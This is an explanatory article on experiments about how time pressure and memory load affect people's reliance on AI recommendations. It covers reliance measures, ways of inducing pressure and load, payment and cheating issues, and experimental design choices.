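# How Time Pressure and Memory Load Affect People's Evaluation of AI Recommendations in Experiments

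## What do these experiments measure, and why might load matter?

In medicine, lending, content moderation and many other fields, an AI system offers a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Psychologists and computer scientists study this arrangement in experiments where volunteers judge a series of cases, each with an AI recommendation, and some of the recommendations are wrong. In a smaller group of these experiments, the researchers also put people under time pressure, for instance with a countdown clock, or give them a memory load, such as a string of digits to remember until the case is over. They then compare these people's decisions with those of people who work without the added pressure or load.

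The comparison matters because organisations often rely on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes, and those reviewers are often busy. It is also easy to misread, because time pressure or memory load may lead people to follow the AI more or to catch fewer of its errors, and either effect can occur without the other.

### The basic trial

Suppose a reviewer, the person who makes the final decision, has to say whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist. The X-ray is her evidence. She also reads on the screen that an AI system has found a fracture. She accepts or rejects this recommendation, then sees the next X-ray. The experimenters know which wrists are broken, so they can mark both the recommendation and her decision as right or wrong.

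Researchers show the AI's recommendation at one of two points in the task. In an advice-first design, it is on the screen from the start, next to the material being judged, such as an X-ray. In an answer-first design, participants commit to an answer on their own, then see the recommendation and decide whether to change their answer. The answer-first design comes from the judge-advisor framework, which psychologists had used to study how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a surge of AI studies using this design around 2020. It now dominates the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

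Asking people to answer before they see the recommendation shows what they would have decided without help, but it also changes the behaviour under study. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they must answer first. It adds that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation once they have spent effort on their own answer. A result from one design may therefore not hold in the other.

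Most experimenters also plant errors, because an accurate system makes too few mistakes in a short session to show how people respond to them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether online hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a classifier that was right 86% of the time. Sixteen randomly chosen reviews would have produced about two wrong recommendations per person, so the team picked reviews that produced eight. Swaroop and colleagues set their simulated AI to give a wrong answer 20% of the time and a second-best answer another 20%, but made its first two recommendations correct, because early errors can put people off an AI for the rest of a session. But there is no reason to expect people who see an error in every second case to accept advice at the same rate as workers whose system fails once in a hundred.

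### Measures of reliance

The most direct measure is over-reliance:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown

It doesn't require a first answer, so it works in both designs. Definitions vary a little. Swaroop and colleagues, for example, also count accepting second-best answers.

Research on older automated aids uses a broader term, automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong automated advice, and these are the errors that measures of over-reliance count. They make errors of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might overlook a fracture she would otherwise have seen because the software marked nothing on the X-ray.

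Wrong-advice trials need a separate analysis because an overall score can hide how people respond to them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants reject wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

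Over-reliance has a weakness of its own: it lumps together people whom the AI talked out of a right answer and people who would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a serious ethical difference, and they use the first answer to separate the two groups. A first answer, a recommendation and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the recommendation are both right or both wrong. In a two-way choice they then agree, and as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from agreement. The other four combinations yield a pair of measures:

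relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, with 1 a perfect score, and they are best read together. Among participants who saw no explanations, Schemmer and colleagues measured a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. These participants therefore switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could pick out wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to change answers.

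The switch rate is simpler:

switch rate = trials on which the reviewer changes her first answer after seeing the recommendation ÷ all trials

Some researchers use a different denominator. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports a switch fraction, which is the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of trials on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's recommendation. The choice of denominator can determine whether a study reports any effect of time pressure.

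When the answer is a number, such as a price or a count, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

If a reviewer first guesses 100, sees a recommendation of 140 and settles on 112, the weight is 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, put the usual average at around 30%. Pooling 129 datasets, they found weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. The weight can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first guess of 100 and advice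 of 102, for example, a final answer of 104 gives a weight of 2. If the advice equals the first guess, the weight is undefined. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, follow the common practice of dropping undefined values, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1.

None of these measures cleanly separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to go along with it. Signal detection theory does, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Treat a wrong recommendation as the signal that the reviewer has to detect. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations she rejects (hits) and F the share of right ones she rejects (false alarms). The function Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Z of 50% is 0 and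 Z of 16% is about −1. Then:

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

response criterion c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity is zero when a participant rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. The criterion rises as she becomes more reluctant to reject recommendations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these formulas on a word puzzle in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present, so a hit meant finding a real theme. People who received bare recommendations had a criterion 0.19 lower than those who had no AI, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed this difference.

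### Reasons to expect an effect

Memory load takes up space in working memory, the small store in which people keep information active while they reason with it. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the contents of working memory last about 15 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed, and it holds about four chunks (familiar units such as words). An older, better-known estimate was seven. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews work in which people recall only about three chunks when experimenters block silent rehearsal. A person checking a recommendation needs this space to keep the relevant features of the case in mind while comparing them with the AI's answer.

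Remembering a string of digits may not take that space away. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that in many current models, a single limited pool of attention supports everything a person holds in mind. On that view, any load should hurt performance. The psychologist Alan Baddeley instead attributes the limits to separate, specialised stores. If he is right, silently repeating digits might barely interfere with inspecting an image.

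It is easier to see why time pressure might matter, since people who must answer quickly gather less evidence. Standard models treat a decision as the accumulation of evidence up to a threshold. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that the best strategy is to lower the threshold as a deadline approaches, which secures an answer in time but makes it somewhat less accurate. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports that hurried people had lower thresholds but also took in evidence faster, which may partly compensate. A reviewer who has gathered less evidence has a weaker opinion of her own to weigh against the AI's.

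Swaroop and colleagues give another reason, based on anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first number or answer. In this account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it until they reach a plausible answer. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop early. If the AI's recommendation is the anchor, time pressure should leave final answers closer to it, including when it is wrong.

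The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent use suggests. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of gradual adjustment in the standard anchoring task. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites evidence that mentally depleted people adjust less, but its own experiment, on people woken at night, found no larger anchoring effect. In addition, when reviewers answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, their own first answer can act as an anchor. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this as one reason why people give advice too little weight, since they stay close to their initial estimate and deliberate less on the advice. The same mechanism therefore predicts that time pressure will pull people towards the AI's recommendation if they see it first, but keep them close to their own answer if they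 give that first.

Load might also make people rely more on advice by lowering their confidence in their own judgment. In a study of advice-taking, Wang and Du asked 94 people to estimate the number of coins in a glass from either clear or blurred photographs. The blurred group was less confident in its estimates (3.01 against 3.52 on a scale from 0 to 6) and gave the advice more weight (0.45 against 0.36), although the two groups trusted the adviser equally. But blur makes the task harder by changing the picture, while time pressure and memory load leave the picture unchanged. Load may lower people's accuracy without their noticing, in which case their confidence would not fall and so would not increase their reliance on advice.

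Time pressure and memory load could equally make people less likely to use a recommendation, because reading and weighing it takes effort. Raees and Papangelis describe people as judging whether the expected benefit of mental effort justifies the effort, and someone with seconds left or digits to rehearse may decide that the advice isn't worth it. The form of the advice also matters. A single word such as "fracture" is easier to take in than the X-ray, so a busy reviewer might use it as a shortcut. But if a paragraph of explanation arrives after she has already answered, skipping it takes the least effort.

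A burden could also increase both kinds of error at once. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that when explanations accompanied the advice, a time limit made participants less likely to follow good advice (relative AI reliance) and less likely to reject bad advice (relative self-reliance).

### The same willingness, different results

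Load might also matter without changing people's attitude to the AI. Suppose a reviewer and an AI each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. The AI is right on 90, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. Working alone and unhurried, she is right 80% of the time. She is therefore wrong on 18 of the 90 X-rays the AI gets right, and right on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, they disagree on only these 26. She cannot tell which answer is right in any of them, and switches to the AI's answer in half.

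That makes 13 switches. She ends with 85 correct answers: 72 on which she and the AI were both right from the start, 9 mistakes that the AI helped her correct, and 4 right answers that she kept despite wrong advice.

If time pressure lowers her unaided accuracy to 65% and nothing else changes, she disagrees with the AI on an average of 38 cases, 31.5 where the AI is right and 6.5 where it is wrong. She switches to the AI's answer in 19 of them. She ends up with 77.5 right answers: 58.5 where she and the AI agreed from the start, 15.75 where she switches to the AI's right answer, and 3.25 where she keeps her own right answer.

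| Measure | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that disagree with the AI, per 100 cases | 26 | 38 |
| Switches, per 100 cases | 13 | 19 |
| Switches as a share of disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Final answers that match the AI, per 100 cases | 87 | 81 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong recommendations that end in a right answer | 40% | 32.5% |
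| Over-reliance | 60% | 67.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Counting switches would suggest that hurry makes people follow the AI more, while counting matching final answers would suggest that they follow it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring willingness to follow as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. By that measure, the X-ray reader's willingness is the same in both columns. Hurry has made her own judgement worse, which is why sensitivity falls by half while the criterion hardly moves, and why she misses more of the AI's errors. If the AI tended to fail on the same difficult X-rays as she does, she would catch even fewer, because fewer of its errors would produce a disagreement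 to alert her.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong cases. When the hurried reviewer in the example disagrees with the AI, the AI is right 83% of the time (31.5 of 38). If she cannot tell which disagreements are its mistakes, she would do best to switch to its answer every time, raising her accuracy from 77.5% to 90%. By this standard she relies on the AI too little, even though she accepts two thirds of its wrong recommendations, which would ordinarily be called over-reliance. But if she always switched, she would catch none of the AI's ten errors, so her review would be of no use to an employer who had hired her to catch them.

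## How do experimenters create time pressure and memory load?

In the X-ray example, hurry lowered the reviewer's unaided accuracy from 80% to 65%, and the calculation didn't depend on what had hurried her. In an experiment the cause matters, because each way of creating time pressure limits something different. A researcher can take the X-ray away after two seconds, refuse late answers or put a countdown on the screen. Depending on the method, the reviewer may lose the chance to look, read, think or just press a button. Memory tasks vary as widely. Following moving dots occupies the eyes, but repeating a number under one's breath doesn't. So two experiments can both report an effect of "load" after placing very different demands on people.

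### Ways to create time pressure

Researchers can limit how long participants inspect the evidence by removing it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then gave participants unlimited time to say whether both photographs showed the same person. The AI's verdict appeared only after this first answer, and the faces did not come back. This method limits inspection time but not deliberation time. It also differs from work such as reviewing X-rays, where reviewers can look at the image again when the software's verdict differs from their own. Participants had to compare the verdict with what they remembered, even in the 10-second condition, so the method added some memory load.

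With a hard deadline, the evidence stays on the screen but late answers don't count. In *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017) used hard deadlines in an economics experiment that didn't involve AI. Participants did sums, solved visual puzzles and chose between payments. Hurried participants had 3 seconds to make a one-click choice and 5 seconds to enter an answer, while unhurried participants had 21 seconds. A deadline limits the total time for looking, thinking and answering, so the two extra seconds for entering an answer keep researchers from mistaking slow typing for poor judgement.

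Under a deadline, participants also sometimes run out of time and give no answer. Deck and colleagues counted missing answers as errors on sums and puzzles, and dropped them on tasks with no objectively right answer. In a study of AI advice, this choice can change the result. If a reviewer sees ten wrong recommendations, accepts four, rejects four and runs out of time on two, her over-reliance rate is 40% if the experimenters keep the late trials and 50% if they drop them. Dropping them may well remove the trials where she was looking hardest for a mistake.

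A visible clock that people can overrun avoids this problem. Haduong and Smith asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and showed them a 30-second timer that continued into negative numbers. Participants earned a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer they gave in time. Swaroop and colleagues used a similar 60-second clock that participants were free to ignore. Participants choose what to cut under such a clock, so one might skim the evidence and another might skip the AI's explanation, yet both could take the same time. The pressure also depends on how seriously people take the clock. Haduong and Smith's participants averaged 30 seconds per review without the timer, the same as the limit, and 20 seconds with it.

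A total budget limits the time for a whole batch of cases. In one experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to treat as many fictional patients as they could. Participants could choose which patients to think about longer, but this left less time for the others. Many jobs impose time pressure in this way. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave pathology staff a 10-second countdown for each image, but they concede that real deadlines require staff to get through a volume of specimens. Hua and colleagues propose a total budget for future face-matching experiments, and cite earlier work in which it could do more damage than a strict limit on each trial. A total budget gives experimenters less control, because fast participants see more cases, and therefore more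 wrong recommendations, than slow ones.

Timed reading applies the vanishing method to text. The experimenter shows a passage for a fixed time, removes it and asks for a judgement. This would suit the study of AI systems that answer in paragraphs, but experiments that time the reading of AI-written text are hard to find. The closest example is Haduong and Smith's experiment, in which participants read reviews of 45 to 120 words and one group was also shown explanations written by ChatGPT. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 11 seconds for the shortest review and the full 30 seconds allowed for the longest, before starting on the explanation. The same limit therefore left plenty of time on some trials and very little on others. Since participants could divide the 30 seconds freely, we also can't tell from their times whether they read the explanation at all.

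A cleaner design would set the display time by the explanation's word count. A 60-word explanation would stay up for 15 seconds at 240 words a minute, or 10 seconds at 360. Even then, readers at the faster rate take in less of each sentence and also lose the chance to reread a claim that looked odd, which is often how people catch mistakes in fluent text.

The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the trial it covers. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to observe the material and the time they had to make a final decision. More time for the final decision made people more likely to follow the AI, while the effect of observation time depended on the task. A single time limit for the whole trial would not have separated these effects.

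### How short is short?

How much pressure a ten-second limit creates depends on the task, so researchers first time a pilot group that works without a limit. Suppose pilot reviewers take a median of 12 seconds per X-ray, with a quarter of their answers taking 8 seconds or less and 95% taking 24 or less. An 8-second limit would force people to speed up on three quarters of the cases, while a 24-second limit would rarely affect them. Percentiles are a safer guide than the mean, because a few long pauses can pull the mean well above the usual time. Hua and colleagues could rely on earlier face-matching experiments, where the average participant answered in 5 to 6 seconds. Two seconds is clearly too short by that standard, and ten is comfortable for most people.

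A time limit can also be so short that people cannot do the task. To avoid this, Deck and colleagues included very easy questions, such as multiplying a number by zero, and ran pilot sessions to find a limit that still let people answer them. In the experiment, 98% of hurried participants got the easy arithmetic questions right. But the same limit stopped many of them from completing equally simple visual patterns, so a limit that works for one task may be too short for another.

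The pilot group should see the AI's recommendations, because they affect how long people take. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, participants without a time limit averaged 63 seconds per case when they worked alone and 48 seconds when they saw the AI's advice from the start. A 60-second limit is therefore tighter for people without AI than for people with it.

Short time limits suit tasks that people normally do quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the pathology experiment, explains that pathologists normally estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at a glance, because counting the cells takes too long for routine work. With a 10-second countdown, they do a familiar task somewhat faster. If people normally do a task slowly, the same countdown might force them to use a method they would never use at work.

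With the invented pilot times for X-rays, and a 60-word AI-written report for the reading trial, the five methods could look like this:

| Method | One hurried trial | What it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing evidence | X-ray for 2 s; untimed first answer; AI recommendation without the X-ray; untimed final answer | Looking |
| Hard deadline | X-ray and recommendation for 8 s; no answers after that | Looking, thinking and answering |
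| Clock that can be overrun | X-ray and recommendation with an 8 s countdown that continues below zero | Whatever the reviewer chooses |
| Total budget | 30 X-rays with recommendations in 4 minutes, or 8 s each on average | Care on the cases she chooses |
| Timed reading | AI-written report for 10 s; untimed answer | Reading and rereading |

Experimenters who compare only two time limits can learn whether extra time changes people's judgement, but they need a range of limits to learn whether judgement declines steadily or collapses below a certain point. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) gave online participants different amounts of time in an AI-assisted task to see how far they moved away from the AI's answer. It used the results to design a strategy for allocating time, then tested that strategy in a second experiment.

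Ideally, the untimed comparison has the same cases, recommendations, instructions and pay as the timed condition. Removing the clock also removes a distraction, so a good control may keep the clock but allow so much time that it almost never runs out. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared limits of 4 and 15 seconds, each with and without AI assistance. Whether 15 seconds counts as unhurried depends on how long people would take without a limit. Swaroop and colleagues' comparison group saw no clock but had the same 20 minutes for the session, so their experiment measures the effect of showing a clock to people who all have limited time. Haduong and Smith's time limit also affected pay, because hurried participants could lose a bonus if they answered correctly but too late.

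### Ways to load memory

Experimenters usually create memory load by asking people to remember a string of digits. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, surveyed earlier load experiments and ran two of their own, in which people remembered either one digit or eight while making economic choices. In the later comparison of methods, Deck and colleagues call memorising strings by far the most common technique in economics and list twelve studies that used five to nine digits.

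They tested it against two alternatives. In the dot task, people memorise which cells of a grid contain dots. In an n-back task, they follow a running series of items and respond whenever the current one matches the item n steps earlier. For a 3-back task with the letters F, K, R, F, the correct response is to click on the second F. The full trials ran as follows:

| Memory task | Before the decision | During the decision (21 s) | Afterwards |
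|---|---|---|---|
| Digit string | 8-digit number for 6 s | Hold the number in mind | Type it within 10 s |
| Dot pattern | 4 × 4 grid with dots for 3 s | Hold the pattern in mind | Rebuild it within 10 s |
| Spoken 3-back | One letter every 3 s for 9 s | One letter every 3 s; click on each repeat | Nothing |

Researchers have displayed dots much more briefly. Deck and colleagues cite one experiment in which participants saw three dots in a 3 × 3 grid for 0.85 seconds before a logic problem, and another in which they saw an 11 × 9 grid for one second and later had to say whether a particular cell had held a dot.

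In a tone-counting task, the participant hears high and low tones while she judges the case, and reports the number of high ones at the end. Each high tone makes her update the count, so she can't keep repeating the same words to herself. Object tracking occupies the eyes. For example, eight identical discs might appear on the screen, and three of them flash for two seconds. All eight then drift about for ten seconds before the participant points out the three that flashed. If she has to judge an X-ray during those ten seconds, she must keep looking away from the X-ray to follow the discs, so the task reduces her inspection time as well as loading her memory.

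In tasks that demand continual updating, experimenters can also vary the pace. *Consistent Failure to Produce a Cognitive Load Effect in Visual Working Memory* (2020) describes a well-established finding that people remember what they are holding in mind less well when a second task occupies their attention for more of the time. If so, presenting a letter every 1.5 seconds should be a heavier burden than presenting one every 3 seconds. But the paper's experiments repeatedly failed to produce the effect for visual material. They also measured damage to memory, whereas studies of AI advice look for damage to the judgements people make while they are remembering something else.

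Deck and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of task affects the size of the effect more than its direction. Memorizing digits and doing the 3-back task hurt performance on sums and puzzles by similar amounts, while memorizing dot patterns had little effect and the time limit had the largest. People strongly affected by one technique tended to be strongly affected by the others. The published version, *On the consistency of cognitive load* (2021), also reports similar behaviour across the techniques. Deck and colleagues recommend digits because the 3-back task is much harder to run. That advice suits experiments that use sums better than those that use X-rays. If people hold words and images in separate memory stores, as Baddeley proposed, a dot pattern should compete more directly with an X-ray for memory than digits do, though the dots in this experiment may have been too easy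 to show whether this happens.

Some researchers build the memory load into a conversation. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot describe four musicians partly in terms of one another, then tell people to remember the fourth musician's details while they made an unrelated choice. This resembles ordinary chatbot use more than memorizing a string of digits does, but a confusing conversation can also tire or annoy people.

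The load must still be present when the judgement begins. In *Too Distracted to Think Straight*, a bachelor's thesis on AI-written true and false statements, Glinkowski (2026) placed the extra tasks before each judgement, so the load may have faded by then. The judges were AI personas standing in for young adults, so the results are not evidence about human reviewers.

### Load size, recall and payment

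Most experiments that use digits to create memory load compare a long number with a single digit, rather than with no number. This is because participants given one digit have almost nothing to remember, but still see the memorising and recall screens and are paid for recall, like those given the long number.

Eight digits are more than most people can comfortably remember, and a longer number does not always create a heavier load. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated one of Deck and Jahedi's experiments with the original software. Participants saw a number for 3 seconds, made a decision, with a limit of 8 or 10 seconds for most tasks, and then had 9 seconds to type the number. They recalled 95% of single digits but only 36% of eight-digit numbers, compared with 43% in the original experiment. Some who failed may have tried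 hard throughout, but anyone who forgets the number at the start and gives up makes the decision without a memory load. Six digits that people keep in mind could therefore be a heavier load than eight that they forget. The digits should also be random, since a familiar date takes up one chunk of memory, while four unrelated digits may take up four.

Participants normally memorise a number before a decision and recall it afterwards. In an answer-first design, they make two decisions, one before seeing the AI's recommendation and one after, so the researcher has to choose when to show the number. If participants see it before their first answer and recall it after their final one, they are under load during both decisions. If they see it only after their first answer, they are under load only when responding to the AI. Researchers could then test whether load affects how people treat advice,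 apart from any harm to their own judgement.

When participants set their own pace, a memory load can also create time pressure, because answering quickly lets them stop holding the digits in memory sooner. Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, let people move through the screens at their own speed, with 4 seconds to memorise a number, up to 11 seconds for a sum and 10 for recall. Deck and colleagues removed the incentive to rush by asking for the number only after the full 21 seconds had passed.

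Researchers pay for both the memory task and the decision task so that participants don't neglect either. Ball and colleagues paid $22 for correct recall and at most $12 for a correct sum. The corresponding figures were $35 and $17 in Deck and colleagues' comparison, and €9 and €7 in Drichoutis and Nayga's. Each team paid more for recall to make sure that participants actually did the memory task, but this also gives participants a reason to put less effort into the decision. Someone who was able to check an AI's answer while remembering digits might accept it unchecked because checking no longer seemed worth the effort.

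Payment rules can also affect how people divide their effort between the decision and the memory task. Deck and colleagues paid each person for one randomly chosen trial, and if it included a memory task, chance determined whether the decision or the memory task counted. Decisions under memory load were therefore less likely to count toward payment than decisions without it. Ball and colleagues reproduced the original effect on arithmetic but not the effects on risk-taking and patience, and they suspect that how people divided their effort explains the difference. If the comparison group memorizes one digit under the same payment rules, both groups have the same financial reason to attend to the decision, though memorizing eight digits still takes more effort for the same money.

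Paying participants for recall also tempts them to cheat. Ball and colleagues point out that participants with one digit to remember could rest a finger on the matching key instead of memorizing it. To prevent cheating, Drichoutis and Nayga had participants clear phones, pens and paper from their desks, disabled copying and pasting, and watched the room with two assistants. They also replaced the text boxes in the main tasks with buttons so that participants couldn't save the number by typing it into a box.

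Experimenters can't supervise people who take part at home, as they do in many studies of AI advice. An online participant can write the digits on paper or photograph the screen, and the researcher will see perfect recall and no effect of load. Showing the digits for less time and offering smaller rewards for recall should help, as should asking people afterwards whether they took notes and promising that an honest answer won't affect their pay. A spoken 3-back task is harder to cheat on, because writing down a letter every three seconds is itself a distraction.

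### Combining time pressure and memory load

Deck and colleagues gave the same people a time limit and three memory tasks, but always separately. To learn how the burdens combine, a researcher needs a 2 × 2 design. This has four conditions: neither burden, time pressure alone, memory load alone, and both. An advice-first version with X-rays could use a one-digit or seven-digit number and the limits of 8 and 24 seconds from the invented pilot group:

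| Seconds from the start | Unhurried trial | Hurried trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Number to remember | Number to remember |
| 4–5 | Blank screen | Blank screen |
| 5–13 | X-ray and AI recommendation; reviewer may answer | X-ray and AI recommendation; reviewer must answer by 13 |
| 13–29 | X-ray and recommendation remain until she answers, or until 29 | Blank screen |
| 29–39 | Recall of the number | Recall of the number |
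| 39–41 | Pause | Pause |

The blank period in the hurried trial keeps time pressure from shortening the memory load. Without it, hurried reviewers would hold the number in memory for about 9 seconds, while unhurried reviewers would hold it for up to 25.

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong recommendations with neither burden, and 50% with either one alone. If the two effects simply add up, over-reliance with both will be 60%. Any departure from that is an interaction:

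interaction = (both − time pressure alone) − (memory load alone − neither)

If over-reliance is 75% in the combined condition, the interaction is (75 − 50) − (50 − 40), or 15 percentage points. Unhurried people may cope with a memory load by taking longer, which a deadline prevents. If over-reliance is 52%, the interaction is −8 points. Perhaps either burden alone is enough to make people accept the AI's recommendation without checking it, so a second adds little. Or perhaps hurried people stopped trying to remember the number, in which case their recall should be worse too. Over-reliance also can't exceed 100%, so if it is already 90% under each burden alone, the combination can't increase it much.

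Interactions are hard to measure precisely. Suppose 100 people each see four wrong recommendations in each condition and accept about half of them. Even if every trial is independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2.5 points for a single condition and 5 points for the interaction, which combines all four conditions. An interaction smaller than about 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. An experiment large enough to detect the effect of time pressure may be far too small to show whether memory load changes that effect.

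The researcher should also vary whether the advice is right within each of the four conditions. Haduong and Smith did this for their pressure conditions, giving each participant four right and four wrong recommendations in each. Without the right ones, a greater willingness to follow the AI looks the same as a poorer ability to spot its errors. Take a reviewer who normally accepts 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones:

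| Under load | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any load | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| She follows the AI more | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| She tells right from wrong less well | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Over-reliance rises from 40% to 50% in both cases. In one, she has become more reluctant to reject any advice, while in the other her ability to tell right advice from wrong has halved.

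Rosbach and colleagues also used a 2 × 2 design, but they crossed time pressure with the presence of AI, which can show whether AI makes up for some of the harm of hurrying. They used a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its mistakes were realistic, but the researchers could not assign them evenly, as Haduong and Smith did.

### The same people or different people?

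In a within-person design, everyone works both with and without the burden. In a between-person design, each participant experiences only one condition. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise that comes from differences in skill, and the saving can be large. If r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions, then for equal precision:

people needed between persons = people needed within persons × 2 ÷ (1 − r)

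If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a between-person experiment needs four times as many participants as a within-person one. This is why researchers who study specialists tend to choose within-person designs. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts, and by this calculation would have needed 112 for a between-person design.

When the same people complete both conditions, the first may affect the second. Deck and colleagues saw some improvement on sums and puzzles as the session went on. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against a clock kept up their pace after it was removed, so they assigned the two conditions to different people in their second experiment. Earlier, unrelated tasks may also affect results. *Learning From (Failed) Replications* (2014) reports a failure to reproduce a large effect of memory load on charitable giving,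 despite using the same procedure and participant pool. The paper suggests that the result depended on where the study came in a longer laboratory session, and three further attempts supported this.

Varying the order helps separate such effects from the effect of time pressure or memory load. Rosbach and colleagues divided their 20 images into two similar sets and randomised which set, and which time condition, each person began with. But everyone judged the images without AI first and with AI two weeks later. If people improved with practice, the AI would seem more helpful than it was, but this would not affect the comparison between hurried and unhurried trials.

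A between-person design avoids carry-over but needs a larger sample. Drichoutis and Nayga assigned 87 students to eight-digit numbers and 91 to single digits, so nobody could compare the two loads or adapt to one before facing the other. For studies of AI advice, a mixed design may work best. Time limits could differ between people, since the habit of hurrying seems to persist, while each person completes one block of trials with long numbers and another with short ones, in random order. Every participant should see both right and wrong recommendations, because sensitivity and criterion can't be calculated for someone who has seen only one kind.

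## How can one tell whether the load worked and a null result means anything?

If an experiment finds that people accept as many wrong recommendations while remembering seven digits as while remembering one, memory load may make no difference. But the participants may also have stopped trying to remember the digits as soon as the X-ray appeared, or seen too few wrong recommendations to reveal a difference. A positive result can also be misleading, because excluding some participants afterwards can create a difference between the groups that the load did not cause.

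### Checks on load, attention and understanding

A manipulation check tests whether participants experienced time pressure or load, for example by asking how rushed they felt. An attention check tests whether they are reading the screen. For example, a question about their favourite colour might include an instruction to select both red and green. A comprehension check tests whether they understood the instructions, such as the warning that the AI can be wrong. A participant can pass the attention and comprehension checks and still be under no load, for example if she understands that she has to remember seven digits but finds it easy.

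Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that always gave financial advice with one that sometimes withheld it. They checked whether people were paying attention and knew which kind of AI they had. These checks didn't measure how demanding people found the advice, so they used separate rating questions for that. They asked these after the last decision to avoid influencing people's decisions.

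When a manipulation check fails, a null result is weak evidence that the factor being studied has no effect. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data to AI projects, a label meant to make data use more transparent did not detectably raise perceived transparency. If the label also left willingness unchanged, we would learn little about whether transparency affects willingness. Similarly, a null result from a countdown that nobody finds stressful is not evidence that reviewers cope well with stress.

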